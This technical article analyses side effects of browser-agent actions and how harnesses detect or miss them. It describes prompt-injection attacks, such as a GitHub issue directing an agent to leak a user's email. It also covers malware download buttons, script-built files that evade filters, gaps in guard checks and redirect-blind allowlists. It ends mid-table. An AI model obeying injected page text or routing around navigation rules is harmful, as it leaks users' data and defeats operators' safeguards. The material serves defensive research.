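# Controlling the Side Effects of Web-Browsing AI Agents: Redirects, Pop-ups, Downloads and Other Effects of an Approved Action

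## What a browser agent does and what counts as a side effect

A browser agent is an AI system in which a language model reads web pages and operates a browser for a user. The user types a request in ordinary language ("book a table for Saturday"), and the system opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons until it completes the task or fails. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examines eight popular agents. Some, like Perplexity's browser Comet, run on the user's own machine, while others, like OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, control a browser on a remote server.

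A common way to guard a browser agent is to check each action before the browser performs it. The action is usually small, such as one click, but it can have side effects, such as redirecting the browser to another site, opening a window, saving a file or changing a setting in the user's account. Whether a safeguard deals with these effects depends first on how one defines a side effect, and the definition is not obvious.

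### The loop

Browser agents work by repeating the same few steps:

1. **Observe.** The system captures the current page and passes it to the model. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents by what the model gets here: a machine-readable version of the page, such as the tree of elements that the browser keeps in memory (the DOM), or a combination such as that tree with a screenshot. Some agents work from screenshots alone.
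2. **Choose an action.** The model picks the next operation in light of the user's task, the page and the steps so far.
3. **Carry it out.** Program code translates the model's reply into a browser command and issues it.
4. **Observe again.** The system captures the resulting page, and the loop continues until the agent completes the task, gets stuck or decides to stop.

The model acts on the browser only through the harness, the ordinary program code that shows it pages and carries out its actions. This code has faults of its own, and *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) traced one of them. The service that ran the model shrank each 1920×1080 screenshot to about 1440×810 before passing it to the model, but the harness treated the model's coordinates as full-size, so every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates. On one real page, the clicks missed their targets by 122 to 189 pixels,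 although the model had aimed to within a few pixels of them.

Browser agents have a short list of possible actions. For version 0.13.3 of Browser Use, an open-source agent, *Back to Basics* (2026) lists clicking (by element number or screen position), entering text, choosing from a dropdown, pressing keys, scrolling, navigating to an address, going back, and switching or closing tabs, plus a few others. The agents in *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated attacker, have ten action types and no command for tabs. The effect of each action depends on the page. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a click that may read an email or delete it, depending on what is at that position on the screen.

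### Logins, origins and injected instructions

The possible effects of a click also depend on which user the website attributes it to. When a user logs in, the site typically gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests to that site. The site then treats those requests as the user's own, whether a person or a program made them. An agent in a logged-in browser can therefore read the user's mail, spend money and change settings without a password.

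Agents start with different amounts of this authority. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that run as browser extensions and get access to the user's open sessions and, depending on permissions, local files. An agent that launches a fresh browser on the same machine starts logged out but can still reach the files. A remote agent starts without access to either, though some remote agents let the user log in during a task and keep that login for later tasks.

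Browsers have long kept sites away from each other's data with the same-origin policy, which limits how code from one origin can interact with content from another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, so www.example.com and login.example.com are different origins, as are the http and https versions of one site (web.dev, *"Same-site" and "same-origin"*). The standard reason for the policy, given in the CS 161 textbook chapter *Same-Origin Policy*, is that a user may have a malicious page and Gmail open together, and the page must not be able to read the user's mail or send any. The policy restricts scripts inside pages, but it does not stop a page from sending the browser to another site, or an agent from reading something on one site and typing it into another.

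Attackers can use that opening through prompt injection, which is text in content the agent reads that the model follows as if the user had written it. The model receives the user's request and the page together and cannot reliably tell them apart. Shapira and colleagues wrote fake system notes that recommended another website "for a more complete analysis". Meng and colleagues analyse an attack on OpenAI's earlier agent Operator, in which text in a public GitHub issue told the agent to fetch the user's private email address from Hacker News and send it to the attacker's site. The attack did not need a script to break the same-origin policy, because the agent itself carried the data from one site to the other.

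### Primary actions, effects and side effects

The *primary action*, *a*, is the single operation that the agent proposes and that a check can examine, such as a click on a named button. The state of the browser when the harness carries out *a* is *s*, which consists of the open pages and their scripts, the tabs, and the cookies that keep the user logged in, along with any other cookies. Carrying out *a* in *s* produces a set of effects, *E*(*a*, *s*). An effect is any change in the browser, on the user's machine or on a server, or any communication, even one that changes nothing.

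The agent proposed the action to get some result *r*, which is in *E*(*a*, *s*) if the action works. A *side effect* is any member of *E*(*a*, *s*) other than *r*, so the set of side effects is *E*(*a*, *s*) \ {*r*}.

The state *s* includes more than what the model sees. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses *s* for a screenshot, which suits its purpose of judging afterwards whether an agent succeeded. But a screenshot does not show cookies or scripts, so the same click can have different effects in two states that look identical to the model. Even the full browser state does not fully determine the outcome, because a server can answer the same request differently from one day to the next. Strictly, then, *E*(*a*, *s*) takes the servers' behaviour as given.

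The set may also lack *r*, in which case everything the action does is a side effect. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes an example in which a page invites the visitor to sign in for member prices and shows a large "Continue" button that links to a malware file. An agent that proposes clicking the button to reach the next page gets a malware download instead.

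### Neighbouring failures

If an agent proposes a click on "Delete account" and the click deletes the account, the damage is the intended result. This is a harmful primary action, and checking the button's label before the click can in principle prevent it.

Misreading the task is also a separate problem from causing side effects, although not everyone uses the term this way. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to compare delivery times for a coolant sensor at two shops, but also put the sensor in the shopping cart unasked. They call this an "unsolicited side-effect", and use the same term for an unrequested warranty, because they compare the whole run with what the user asked for. If we compare the result with the click instead, the item in the cart is what "Add to cart" is for, so an agent that clicked it deliberately chose the wrong action. The warranty was a side effect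 if the shop added it without notice to an ordinary "Buy", but if the agent clicked "Add warranty", that was a wrong primary action.

Other evaluations also count side effects per task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on tasks that asked only for information, so any write to the system was unrequested. It found such writes on 9 of 465 tasks for an agent using a command line and 2 of 466 for one using predefined tools. *LegacyWorld* (2026) examines what failed runs leave behind in files and records. These counts are useful for comparing agents, but they don't separate wrong actions from right actions that did too much. A stricter check on proposed actions may catch an unrequested "Add to cart" click, but it is much less likely to catch a warranty that comes with a properly approved purchase.

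Some cases count as side effects under either definition. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, an agent that the user had asked to upload a code repository to GitLab also uploaded a secret access key in one of the project's files.

*E*(*a*, *s*) also excludes later consequences in the world. If a click saves a program to disk, the saved program is a side effect of the click, but what it does when someone runs it next week is not. The set includes only effects that occur before the browser and the servers finish processing the action. This boundary is slightly blurry because a script may wait a minute before it sends a request, and that request still counts as an effect of the click that started the script.

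### Hard cases

**A login through an identity provider.** The agent clicks "Sign in" at a shop that uses another company, the identity provider, to handle logins. The browser goes to the provider's site and returns with proof of who the user is. Here *r* is the logged-in session at the shop. The visit to another origin is a side effect, as is any record the provider keeps of it. The login can't happen without that visit, so side effects can be necessary, and a safeguard that blocked all of them would make many sites unusable.

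**A download the user asked for.** The file is *r*, so its arrival is not a side effect. The file behind the "Continue" button was one, although the browser event is the same in both cases. Software that detects only that a file arrived needs a record of the click's purpose to classify it, and the wording of that record matters. Suppose the user asked only "how much did I pay in March?" and the agent clicked a link expecting to read the figure on a page. If the site downloads a document instead, the saved file is a side effect, though a minor one.

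Suppose each page of a shop's website sends an analytics request that reports the visit to a measurement company. The agent did not open the page to send this report, so the report is a side effect, though usually a minor one. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for the protocol browsers use to request pages, defines a request as "safe" if the client asks for no change on the server, even if the request causes one. For example, most servers write a log entry, and a click on an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Fielding does not hold the client responsible for these effects because the client did not request them. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the report still matters to a user who wants to keep the visit private.

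Ukani and colleagues list consent to "future updates" during a purchase among the choices that an agent may make against its user's wishes. If the consent box is already ticked when the page loads and the agent clicks "Place order", the shop records both an order and a subscription to marketing email, and the subscription is a side effect. If the agent ticks an empty box, the tick is a separate primary action that can be reviewed. If small print says that every order includes a subscription, the subscription is predictable but still a side effect. The later emails are consequences of the subscription.

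None of these cases needs an attacker. Ordinary site design can do serious damage. Fielding warns of addresses containing something like "do=delete", where merely following a link removes content. Applications are not supposed to work this way, but MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that the web server cannot enforce the rule. Agent error also causes side effects. When the harness in Han's tests misplaced a click, anything that happened at the wrong spot was a side effect of an action the model had chosen correctly. Attackers cause side effects too, as with the malware button. It is often hard to tell the cause from the effect alone, since an unrequested file may come from a careless site, a misplaced click or an attacker.

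### The invoice example

The following example is constructed, and its site names stand for no real companies. A user who has logged in to shop.example asks a browser agent for the March invoice. The agent opens the billing page and proposes *a*, a click on the button "Download invoice". An action check approves it, quite sensibly, since the button is on the right page and its label matches the request. The click then has six effects:

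| Effect | What happens | How it relates to the request |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | The browser passes through track.example, which can record the visit | Side effect, perhaps ordinary visitor measurement |
| *e*₂ | The browser continues to files.example | Side effect, but necessary, because files.example holds the invoice |
| *e*₃ | A new tab opens on offers.example | Side effect, a nuisance, and a page whose text the agent may read |
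| *e*₄ | The March invoice arrives | The intended result *r* |
| *e*₅ | A program that nobody requested arrives too | Side effect, dangerous if someone runs it |
| *e*₆ | A request to shop.example changes a billing preference | Side effect, made with the user's authority |

So *E*(*a*, *s*) = {*e*₁, …, *e*₆} and *r* = *e*₄. The same-origin policy keeps scripts on offers.example from reading the shop's pages, but it prevents none of these effects, including the opening of the tab. If the request behind *e*₆ comes from the shop's own page, it carries the user's cookie like any other request from that page.

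At the next observation, the agent may see the new tab or a billing page that looks unchanged. Neither view necessarily shows the program or the changed preference. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* check that the requested state exists, but not whether anything else changed. A test built that way would find the invoice and score the run as a success.

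## How redirects, pop-ups and downloads arise and how software detects them

How the browser produces each of the five side effects of the click on "Download invoice" determines whether software can catch it. The browser can hold some effects back until a program approves them, reports others only once they have started, and gives no signal for a few.

### Redirects

Most redirects come from a server. When the browser requests an address, the server can reply with a status code in the 300s and a `Location` header that contains another address. The browser then requests that address, and the next server can reply in the same way. Every server in the chain receives a request and can log it, but the user sees only the last page.

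The status code also determines what the browser sends to the new address. After a 307 or 308, the browser repeats the original request in full, so form data that the agent submits to one site can reach another. After a 301, 302 or 303, it requests the new address without the form data.

A page can also send the browser to another address after the page has loaded. It may contain a refresh instruction, which makes the browser load another address after a set number of seconds, or a script may assign a new address to the window. The script can compute that address when it runs and wait for a timer or a click before using it. For detection, the important difference is that a server redirect continues an existing request, whereas a refresh instruction or a script starts a new one. Some tools that can block new requests cannot block the later steps of a redirected one.

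None of this is visible in the link. A link's text need not match its destination, and a script can change the destination as the mouse button goes down. Even when the destination is accurate, it is only the first address in the chain, and the server chooses the next one only when the request arrives. Software that inspects the link before the click can therefore predict the first request but not the final page.

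### New windows, tabs and dialogs

A page opens a new window or tab mainly when a script calls `window.open` or the user follows a link whose `target` is `_blank`. Playwright, a Microsoft library that many harnesses use to control browsers, reports both with the same pop-up event.

Dialogs are message boxes that the browser itself draws. An `alert` shows a message, a `confirm` offers OK and Cancel, a `prompt` takes text, and a `beforeunload` dialog lets the user choose whether to leave the page. The page's scripts pause until someone answers and can then act on the answer. If a shop asks "Switch to monthly billing?" in a `confirm` dialog, pressing OK can change the account.

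An overlay looks like a pop-up window but consists of ordinary page elements, so the browser has no event for it. This causes errors as well as missed effects. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes how an agent that works from a text version of the page may click something behind an open dialog if the text does not show which elements are on top.

Browsers let a page open a pop-up only after a recent user gesture, such as a click or key press, and opening the window uses up that permission. The browser therefore blocks an advertisement that calls `window.open` as the page loads, but allows the same call inside a button's click handler. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that such checks are based on the assumption that a human performs each action and sees each page, which is no longer true when an agent drives the browser.

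Whether an agent's click satisfies the rule depends on how the harness delivers it. According to Playwright's *Page* reference, the ordinary click command scrolls the element into view and clicks it with a simulated mouse. This input goes through the browser's own input system, so the browser counts it as a gesture. Playwright can also create a click event inside the page, which is equivalent to a script calling the element's `click()` function. Browsers mark such events as made by a script and don't count them as gestures on their own. Some automation setups start the browser with its pop-up blocker off, in which case the rule offers no protection.

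With the blocker on, the rule still stops windows that open without a click. But it cannot distinguish a click meant to open a window from one meant to fetch an invoice, so a page that gets any real click from an agent can usually use it to open one window.

### Downloads

The server's response usually determines whether the browser displays content or saves it. A `Content-Disposition: attachment` header makes the browser save the response as a file, and browsers also save types of content they cannot display. When a click starts a download, the tab normally stays on the same page, which is why the billing page in the invoice example can look unchanged.

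A link can also have a `download` attribute, which indicates that the browser should save the destination instead of opening it. Browsers follow this for files from the page's own origin. For files from another origin, they generally ignore the attribute and use the server's headers to determine whether to save or open the file.

A script can also build a file in the browser's memory, give it a temporary address that begins with `blob:`, and activate a download link to that address. The file's contents may have arrived earlier, in pieces or encrypted, as part of an ordinary script. Because the browser never requests a program over the network, attackers use this technique to get malware past filters that look for program files in network traffic.

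### Background requests and links to other programs

Pages send many requests that do not change what the user sees. Scripts fetch data, invisible images report visits, and a beacon can send a last message while the page is closing. A page can also open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection to a server. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages and a median of 66 third parties per site among the top thousand sites. A person could not realistically review every request a click triggers.

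Some sites also install a service worker, a script that sits between the site's pages and the network. It can answer a page's request from stored data or send a request of its own, which makes the page's traffic harder to monitor.

Some links open a program outside the browser. An address that begins with `mailto:` opens the mail program, and a video-call application can register its own prefix. The browser passes the address to the operating system, often after showing a confirmation box that is not part of the page. There is no web request to block, so the address's prefix is the main warning. In version 0.0.55 of Playwright MCP, a version of Playwright that a model can call as a set of tools, Microsoft limited browser navigation to `http:`, `https:`, `about:` and `data:` addresses by default. That should stop an agent from opening other kinds of address directly, but the limit may not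 apply to links the agent clicks inside a page, because those take a different path through the browser.

### Interception and notification

Software can detect an effect by interception, where the browser holds the effect until the software allows or blocks it, or by notification, where the software receives an event while the effect goes ahead.

Most harnesses for Chromium browsers rely on the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface through which an outside program controls the browser and receives its events. Harnesses can intercept requests with the protocol's `Fetch` commands, which let a client replace the browser's network layer with its own code, according to the documentation for chromedp, a library that uses the protocol. Once a harness has enabled these commands, each matching request produces a `Fetch.requestPaused` event and waits until the harness lets it continue, makes it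 fail or supplies a response. The harness can also ask the browser to pause at the response, when a redirect or an attachment header is already visible.

The protocol treats each step of a redirect separately. According to React Native's hosted copy of the protocol reference, header changes do not carry over to later steps, but the harness can change the new request that a redirect produces. A harness working at this level can therefore approve the request to track.example and still refuse the one to files.example.

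Other events only notify software. `Page.windowOpen` reports that a window is about to open, `Page.frameNavigated` reports that a new document has replaced the old one, and `Browser.downloadWillBegin` reports the start of a download. Software can still close a tab or cancel an unfinished download, but by then the server has already received a request. Some effects have no event. For example, the protocol does not report ordinary permission prompts, such as a request to use the camera, so a harness has to grant or deny those permissions in advance.

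Browser developers face the same choice in designing safety features. Chromium's *How Safe Browsing Lookup Interacts with Navigation* lists three points at which code inside the browser can delay a load: before the request, at a redirect and when the response arrives. Safe Browsing, which checks addresses for known dangers, delays the load only at the last point. The browser sends the request while the check runs and withholds the response until the check finishes. This protects the user from a harmful page but does not stop the request from reaching that page's server.

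The table gives the earliest useful signal for each effect.

| Effect | Signal | Earliest moment of detection | Can software still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server redirect | `Fetch.requestPaused` for each step; Playwright's `request` event | After one server replies, before the browser contacts the next | Yes with `Fetch`; Playwright's routing covers only the first request |
| Refresh instruction or script navigation | A new page request | Before the request leaves | Yes, with `Fetch` or Playwright's routing |
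| New window or tab | `Page.windowOpen`; the tab's first request; Playwright's `page` and `popup` events | Before the first request leaves, if interception covers new tabs | Yes at that point; later, software can only close the tab |
| Browser dialog | `Page.javascriptDialogOpening`; Playwright's `dialog` event | When the dialog opens and the page waits | No, but software can choose the answer |
| Overlay | No browser event | When software next inspects the page | No, but the agent can close it |
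| Download from a server | Response headers; `Browser.downloadWillBegin`; Playwright's `download` event | When the response headers arrive | Yes, but the server already has the request |
| File assembled by a script | `Browser.downloadWillBegin`; Playwright's `download` event | When saving starts | Software can cancel the save, but has no file request to block |
| Background request | `Fetch.requestPaused`; Playwright's `request` event | Before the request leaves | Usually; service workers need separate treatment |
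| Link to another program | No web request | Before the click, from the prefix of the address | Mainly through browser or system settings |

How early software detects a pop-up depends on the signal it uses. In Playwright, a browser context is a separate browsing session with its own cookies, and it can contain many tabs. According to Playwright's *BrowserContext*, the event for a new page fires at the earliest when the first response has started loading. By then the new site has the full address of the request, including any data in it. Navigation events are no quicker. According to Chromium's *Special Case URLs*, every new window starts with an empty document, but that document produces no navigation event of its own if the window was opened with a real address. A harness that waits for a navigation event therefore gets nothing until the destination responds.

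### Where Playwright's interception stops

Playwright has its own way to intercept requests, called routing. The harness registers a handler, and each matching request waits until the handler continues, answers or aborts it. The current documentation, for version 1.59, still lists three gaps in routing.

First, if the response is a redirect, Playwright calls the handler only for the first address. A bug report that Lightrun republishes describes an example from the BBC's website. Clicking "Sign in" took the browser through session.bbc.co.uk, which redirected it to account.bbc.com. The developer's test waited for a request to account.bbc.com and registered a handler for all addresses. Playwright reported the request to account.bbc.com but never called the handler for it, so the harness had no chance to stop it.

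Second, a handler attached to one page does not catch the first request of a pop-up that the page opens. The documentation recommends attaching the handler to the whole browser context instead, which catches that request but not redirects inside the new tab. In another report republished by Lightrun, a click opened a tab that redirected several times, and a developer found that context-level routing missed some of the steps.

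The third gap is that a page's handler does not receive requests that a service worker has intercepted. Playwright recommends blocking service workers when using routing, though a site that depends on its service worker may lose some functions. WebSockets need a separate handler, which covers only connections that the page makes after the harness registers it.

Playwright's *Route* explains that when software changes a request's address, method or body, the change applies only to the original request, whereas changed headers also apply to any redirects that follow. A harness that removes personal data from a request body therefore cannot assume that the change will carry over to a redirect. If it adds an access token in a header, a redirect may send the token to another site.

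Redirects also bypass a setting in Playwright MCP that lets an operator list the origins that the browser may request. If shop.example is on the list and redirects the browser to a site that is not, the list does not stop the move. Playwright's *Configuration* says that the lists do not affect redirects and calls them "convenience defenses", "not a security boundary". The description of the allowed-origins option in Playwright's introductory documentation repeats both warnings. However, Playwright's *Networking and Security* presents the setting as a way to ensure that an agent only accesses trusted content.

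*Networking and Security* warns users never to browse untrusted web content with Playwright or Playwright MCP, because such content can escape the browser and run code on the machine. A general-purpose browser agent can hardly follow that advice, so its operator needs isolation outside Playwright, and the origin lists are best treated as protection against accidents.

### What harnesses do with the events

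Browser Use, the open-source agent from the previous section, divides this work among several event handlers. The details below come from a public fork of its code, and newer releases may differ.

The security handler in Browser Use enforces rules about which addresses the agent may visit. It responds to three events:

- **The harness is about to navigate to an address.** The check runs before the page loads, so it can prevent the request.
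- **A navigation has finished.** The check runs after any redirects and can catch a forbidden final address, but the page has already loaded.
- **A new tab exists.** The harness can close the tab, but the tab may already have sent its first request. If the tab still shows its initial empty document, the address in the event may not be the real destination.

Browser Use's "Popups" handler deals with dialogs, not windows. It automatically accepts them, including `confirm` dialogs, while the page is waiting for an answer, whether or not the page has finished loading. Browser Use also has a downloads handler, which tracks the files the browser saves and makes them available to the agent. This handler acts once a download has begun and is mainly meant to deliver files, not to judge whether the user wanted them.

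Other tools answer the same dialog differently. Playwright dismisses all dialogs if the harness has registered no listener. If there is a listener, it must answer, or the page freezes and the click never finishes. agent-browser's *Add auto-dismissal for alert and beforeunload dialogs* accepts `alert` and `beforeunload` automatically but requires an explicit answer to `confirm` and `prompt`. So for the question "Switch to monthly billing?", Browser Use presses OK, Playwright presses Cancel by default, and agent-browser leaves the choice to the agent. The last option seems safest for questions with consequences, because the answer becomes an action that a check can examine. Automatic acceptance mainly keeps the agent from getting stuck.

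Nous Research's *fix(security): add SSRF protection to browser_navigate* (2026) adds a check to the Hermes agent for public addresses that redirect to private ones, such as the internal address where cloud machines can obtain their own credentials. After the navigation, the harness examines the final address. If it is private, the harness moves the tab to a blank page and returns an error, so that the model cannot read the content. By then the browser has already sent the request to the internal server, and the check cannot undo any change the request caused.

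### The event log for the invoice click

The invoice example can now be traced event by event. Suppose the button runs a script on shop.example that changes the billing preference, opens a tab on offers.example and sends the current tab to track.example. That server redirects to files.example, which returns the invoice as an attachment. The new tab then assembles the unwanted program in a script. A harness that uses Playwright, with routing for the whole browser context and listeners on both tabs, might record this log:

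| Step | Event | Effect | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `request`: data sent to shop.example | *e*₆, preference change | Abort the request before it leaves |
| 2 | `request`: offers.example, in a new tab | *e*₃, new tab | Abort the request before it leaves |
| 3 | `request`: track.example | *e*₁, recorded visit | Abort the request before it leaves |
| 4 | `response`: track.example redirects to files.example | Start of *e*₂ | Note the new address |
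| 5 | `request`: files.example | *e*₂, visit to the file server | Note the request; the routing handler does not run |
| 6 | `page` and `popup`: offers.example has responded | *e*₃, new tab | Close the tab |
| 7 | `download` in the billing tab | *e*₄, the invoice | Keep or cancel the file |
| 8 | `download` in the new tab | *e*₅, the program | Cancel the file |

The order of the steps can vary because the two tabs load independently. Some of the choices in the last column are also more useful than others. At step 3, the harness can't refuse track.example without giving up the invoice, because the redirect from track.example leads to it. At step 5, the harness can detect that the browser is going to files.example but can't use routing to stop it, whereas a harness using `Fetch` directly could. At step 1, the harness can prevent harm, but only if it can recognise a preference change in the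 request, which is the task of request policies. There is no file request before step 8 because the script made the program inside the browser.

A less complete setup misses much of this. Playwright reports a download on the page where it starts, so a listener attached only to the billing tab records the invoice but not the program. The three security events in Browser Use would probably do little better, since only the new tab is likely to trigger a check. The agent clicked a button and did not ask to open an address, so nothing triggers the check before navigation. In the billing tab, the response turns into a download, so the tab never finishes navigating and the check after navigation has no final address to examine.

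Even when the harness records an effect, it may do so too late to inform the model's next action. According to Playwright's documentation, Playwright MCP by default waits 500 milliseconds after each action for the resulting work to settle. If offers.example takes a second to respond, the model may receive its next view of the billing page and choose its next action before the new tab and the program appear in the log.

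## What is missed when only the proposed action is checked

An action check gives its verdict on the invoice click before any of the eight events in the log occurs, so it can use only the user's request, the agent's proposal and whatever it receives about the page. Treating its approval as sufficient depends on an argument with three premises:

1. **Information:** The check receives enough to determine what the action will do.
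2. **Stability:** The page does not change between the check and the action.
3. **Acceptance:** Whoever approves the action thereby accepts all its effects.

Therefore, an approved action is safe.

A harness that checks only the click relies on all three premises, though probably no developer would defend the argument in these words, and the browser makers discussed below add other safeguards. The stability premise is about timing, but the information and acceptance premises can fail even on a page that never changes.

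### What three action checks receive

To train and test action checks, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. Trained annotators gave each action one of three risk levels:

- **SAFE:** The effects are trivial and the user can undo them at once. Examples are typing a review without submitting it and following a link to another page.
- **LOW:** The consequences are minor and reversible and affect only the user, as with logging out or adding an item to a cart.
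- **HIGH:** The consequences are significant or irreversible, or may affect other people or carry legal or financial risk. Posting a public review, sending an email and deleting an account all count.

A guard model then predicts the level. It receives either a screenshot with a box around the target element or the page's accessibility tree, a structured list of elements that browsers produce for screen readers. It also gets a description of the element, the address of the current page and the proposed action. The prompts have no field for the click's destination, the scripts attached to the button or the requests those scripts would send.

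Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of this data. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and its recall on high-risk actions (the share of them that it labelled HIGH) rose from 20% to 76%. The trained guard still missed about one high-risk action in four, and about one in three on social and entertainment sites, which the training data left out. Larger general-purpose models without this training stayed below 60% on both measures, though they date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better. Zheng and colleagues set a demanding standard for deployment, pointing out that even a guard with 95% recall lets one high-risk action in twenty through.

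Some of the guard's errors come from reading too much into a label. In one case, it rated a "Checkout" button HIGH although the button only led to the next step of a booking. The opposite error, where a harmless label hides a harmful effect, matters more for side effects, but the accuracy figures reveal little about it. Following a link is SAFE by definition, so even a guard with perfect accuracy would approve a link that reports the user's visit to three other companies. The annotators could revise a risk label after seeing what an action did, but they carried out actions only when they were unsure of the risk, so they could easily have missed a silent background request.

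Google's Chrome gives its check much less of the page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that judges whether each action planned by the main model serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. It can veto the action and send feedback so that the main model can plan again. Parker concedes that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler. He does not list the metadata or report how often the critic is right. A description such as "click the button 'Download invoice'" would describe the click's expected result, but not what the page will actually do.

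When a page moves to a new origin on its own, Chrome uses the same critic to check that move separately, even if the preceding click was approved. Chrome also limits which origins the agent may use, and the agent tries to get the user's permission before making purchases or sending messages.

Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes the relevance checks in a preview of the Edge browser's agent. A second model checks for signs that the agent has drifted from its task, and if a site seems unrelated, Edge pauses and asks the user whether to continue. Microsoft's example is a question about en.wikipedia.org, so the check relies mainly on the site's identity as evidence of effects. It could expose a redirect to an unrelated site, but a changed setting on the right site would still look relevant.

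In the preview, Microsoft disabled downloads in Edge, blocked links that open other programs and prevented the agent from changing a site's permissions. These blocks apply whatever the agent meant to click, even if the relevance check is wrong.

### Same view, different effects

The information premise has a problem that a more capable model cannot solve. An action check computes a verdict *C*(*u*, *a*, *v*(*s*)) from the user's request *u*, the proposed action *a* and a view *v*(*s*) of the browser state *s*. Suppose that two states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, produce the same view, but the same click only fetches an invoice in *s*₁ and also changes a billing preference in *s*₂. Because the check has identical inputs, it returns the same verdict in both states, random variation aside, so it must either block the harmless click or allow the harmful one.

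A better model can estimate more accurately which state is more likely, and that may prevent a good deal of harm. But to tell the two states apart, the check needs more input, or something else has to check again once the click has started to take effect.

The page views that checks inspect often leave out an action's effects. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* points out that a button's destination, including a direct download, is in the page's HTML but not in the screenshot that some checks inspect. Structured views leave things out too. Iqbal notes that a script can define what a custom element does, so the element's tag alone does not show what it will do. He also notes that a hidden form field is missing from the accessibility tree, although the browser submits it with the rest of the form. A guard that reads this tree could approve "Place order"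 without detecting a hidden field that subscribes the user to a newsletter.

One remedy is to give the check the element's HTML. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Supervisor, a module that examines actions before an agent carries them out. Many agents describe every interaction as a "click", so Supervisor uses a language model to label each click by what it appears to do: navigate, download, authorize, delete, submit, write or other. The model receives the element's HTML and the visible text nearby, and is prompted not to guess at behaviour that these do not show. For example, it labels a link as a download if the HTML contains a `download` attribute and the address of a program.

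Supervisor compares the label with permissions it derived from the user's request at the start of the task. The lowest permission level allows only navigation, the next also allows risky clicks such as downloads and authorizations, and the highest allows the agent to change or submit content. If a user asked only to read product reviews, Supervisor should block a click that the classifier labels as a download.

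Wu and colleagues tested five open-source agents on 500 tasks with deceptive web pages. Without a defence, 67.5% of the attacks succeeded on average, including 69.9% of those meant to cause a malicious download and 80.9% of those meant to obtain an unnecessary permission. Supervisor cut the average attack success rate by 78.1% in relative terms. In a further test on 100 tasks, with seven models in turn running the checks, about 17% of attacks still succeeded. With Supervisor, tasks took only 7.7% longer, and the completion rate on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 81.7% to 79.0%.

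These results are for the whole module, which also checks the page against known facts and classifies what the agent types. Wu and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the click classifier. They examined 50 attacks that got past Supervisor and found that one cause was a vague request. When the request was only to "complete the form", the module granted enough permission for a malicious field to pass.

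Wu and colleagues marked the dangerous page elements in advance and counted an attack as successful if the agent's action log contained the matching click or input. The test therefore measured whether Supervisor keeps agents away from those elements. If an unmarked button had done something extra, that would not have counted as a failure. The classifier also returns one label per click, so it cannot represent a button that both downloads a file and changes a setting.

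### A rule on one tool

Some action checks are fixed rules about the agent's tools, which are the commands that the harness offers the model. Meng and colleagues considered such a rule as a defence against the GitHub attack described earlier, which sent the agent to Hacker News for the user's email address. The rule would stop the agent from navigating directly to Hacker News. In preliminary experiments with Browser Use, this failed because the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

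The experiment shows that an agent can take this detour, but Meng and colleagues report no success rates, so it is unclear how often an agent will. The possibility alone undermines the rule, because the user cares whether the agent reaches Hacker News and the rule covers only one command for getting there. The rule allows the agent to search and to click a search result, which together produce the forbidden state. A developer who also blocked the search engine would still have to deal with links on other pages, redirects and tabs that are already open. Meng and colleagues conclude that nobody could list and block every sequence of actions that leads to a given state.

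This is an instance of the semantic gap, the difference between what a rule is about and what the checking software receives. The gap is wider for clicks than for navigation, because a navigation command at least contains an address. In Meng and colleagues' example, a rule that allows a click only at position (246, 1023) would be useless, because each page can have a different button there. A useful rule about clicks would have to be based on what each click leads to, and the check lacks that information. Meng and colleagues therefore apply their rules to network requests.

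The experiment does not show that every action check would fail in this case. A model that compared each step with the user's request might flag a search for Hacker News by an agent investigating a GitHub issue. But judging steps one at a time can miss harm that builds up across them. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a guard that examines both the image at the click's position and the agent's stated reason for clicking, and flags the click if either looks dangerous. The guard's stated limits include cumulative harm from a series of clicks that are each safe on their own.

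### Approving the click and accepting its effects

Even if a check received a complete list of effects, approving the action might not mean accepting all of them. Approval plausibly covers the intended result and whatever that result requires. For example, someone who approves a login through an identity provider can hardly object to the visit to that provider. But approval does not cover a warranty that the shop has added to the cart.

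*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) uses this case to describe an easily missed failure. The user wants the product, so clicking "Checkout" is the right action, but the current state of the cart makes its consequence wrong. If a check can only approve or reject the click, neither option is good, because approving it also buys the unwanted warranty and rejecting it prevents the purchase the user wants.

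When their system, Veer, predicts that a proposed action will have an unauthorized consequence, it identifies the part of the page's state responsible and plans browser steps to correct it before the agent acts, such as removing the warranty. It verifies each step on the live page before returning control to the agent. Yang and colleagues compared Veer with other defences on two benchmarks of dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. The table gives the results for 88 TrickyArena configurations with one dark pattern each and for 315 WebDecept shopping configurations.

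| Defence | TrickyArena: unwanted outcome | TrickyArena: task completed | TrickyArena: completed with no unwanted outcome | WebDecept: unwanted outcome | WebDecept: task completed | WebDecept: completed with no unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 80.7% | 60.2% | 37.5% | 47.6% | 28.6% |
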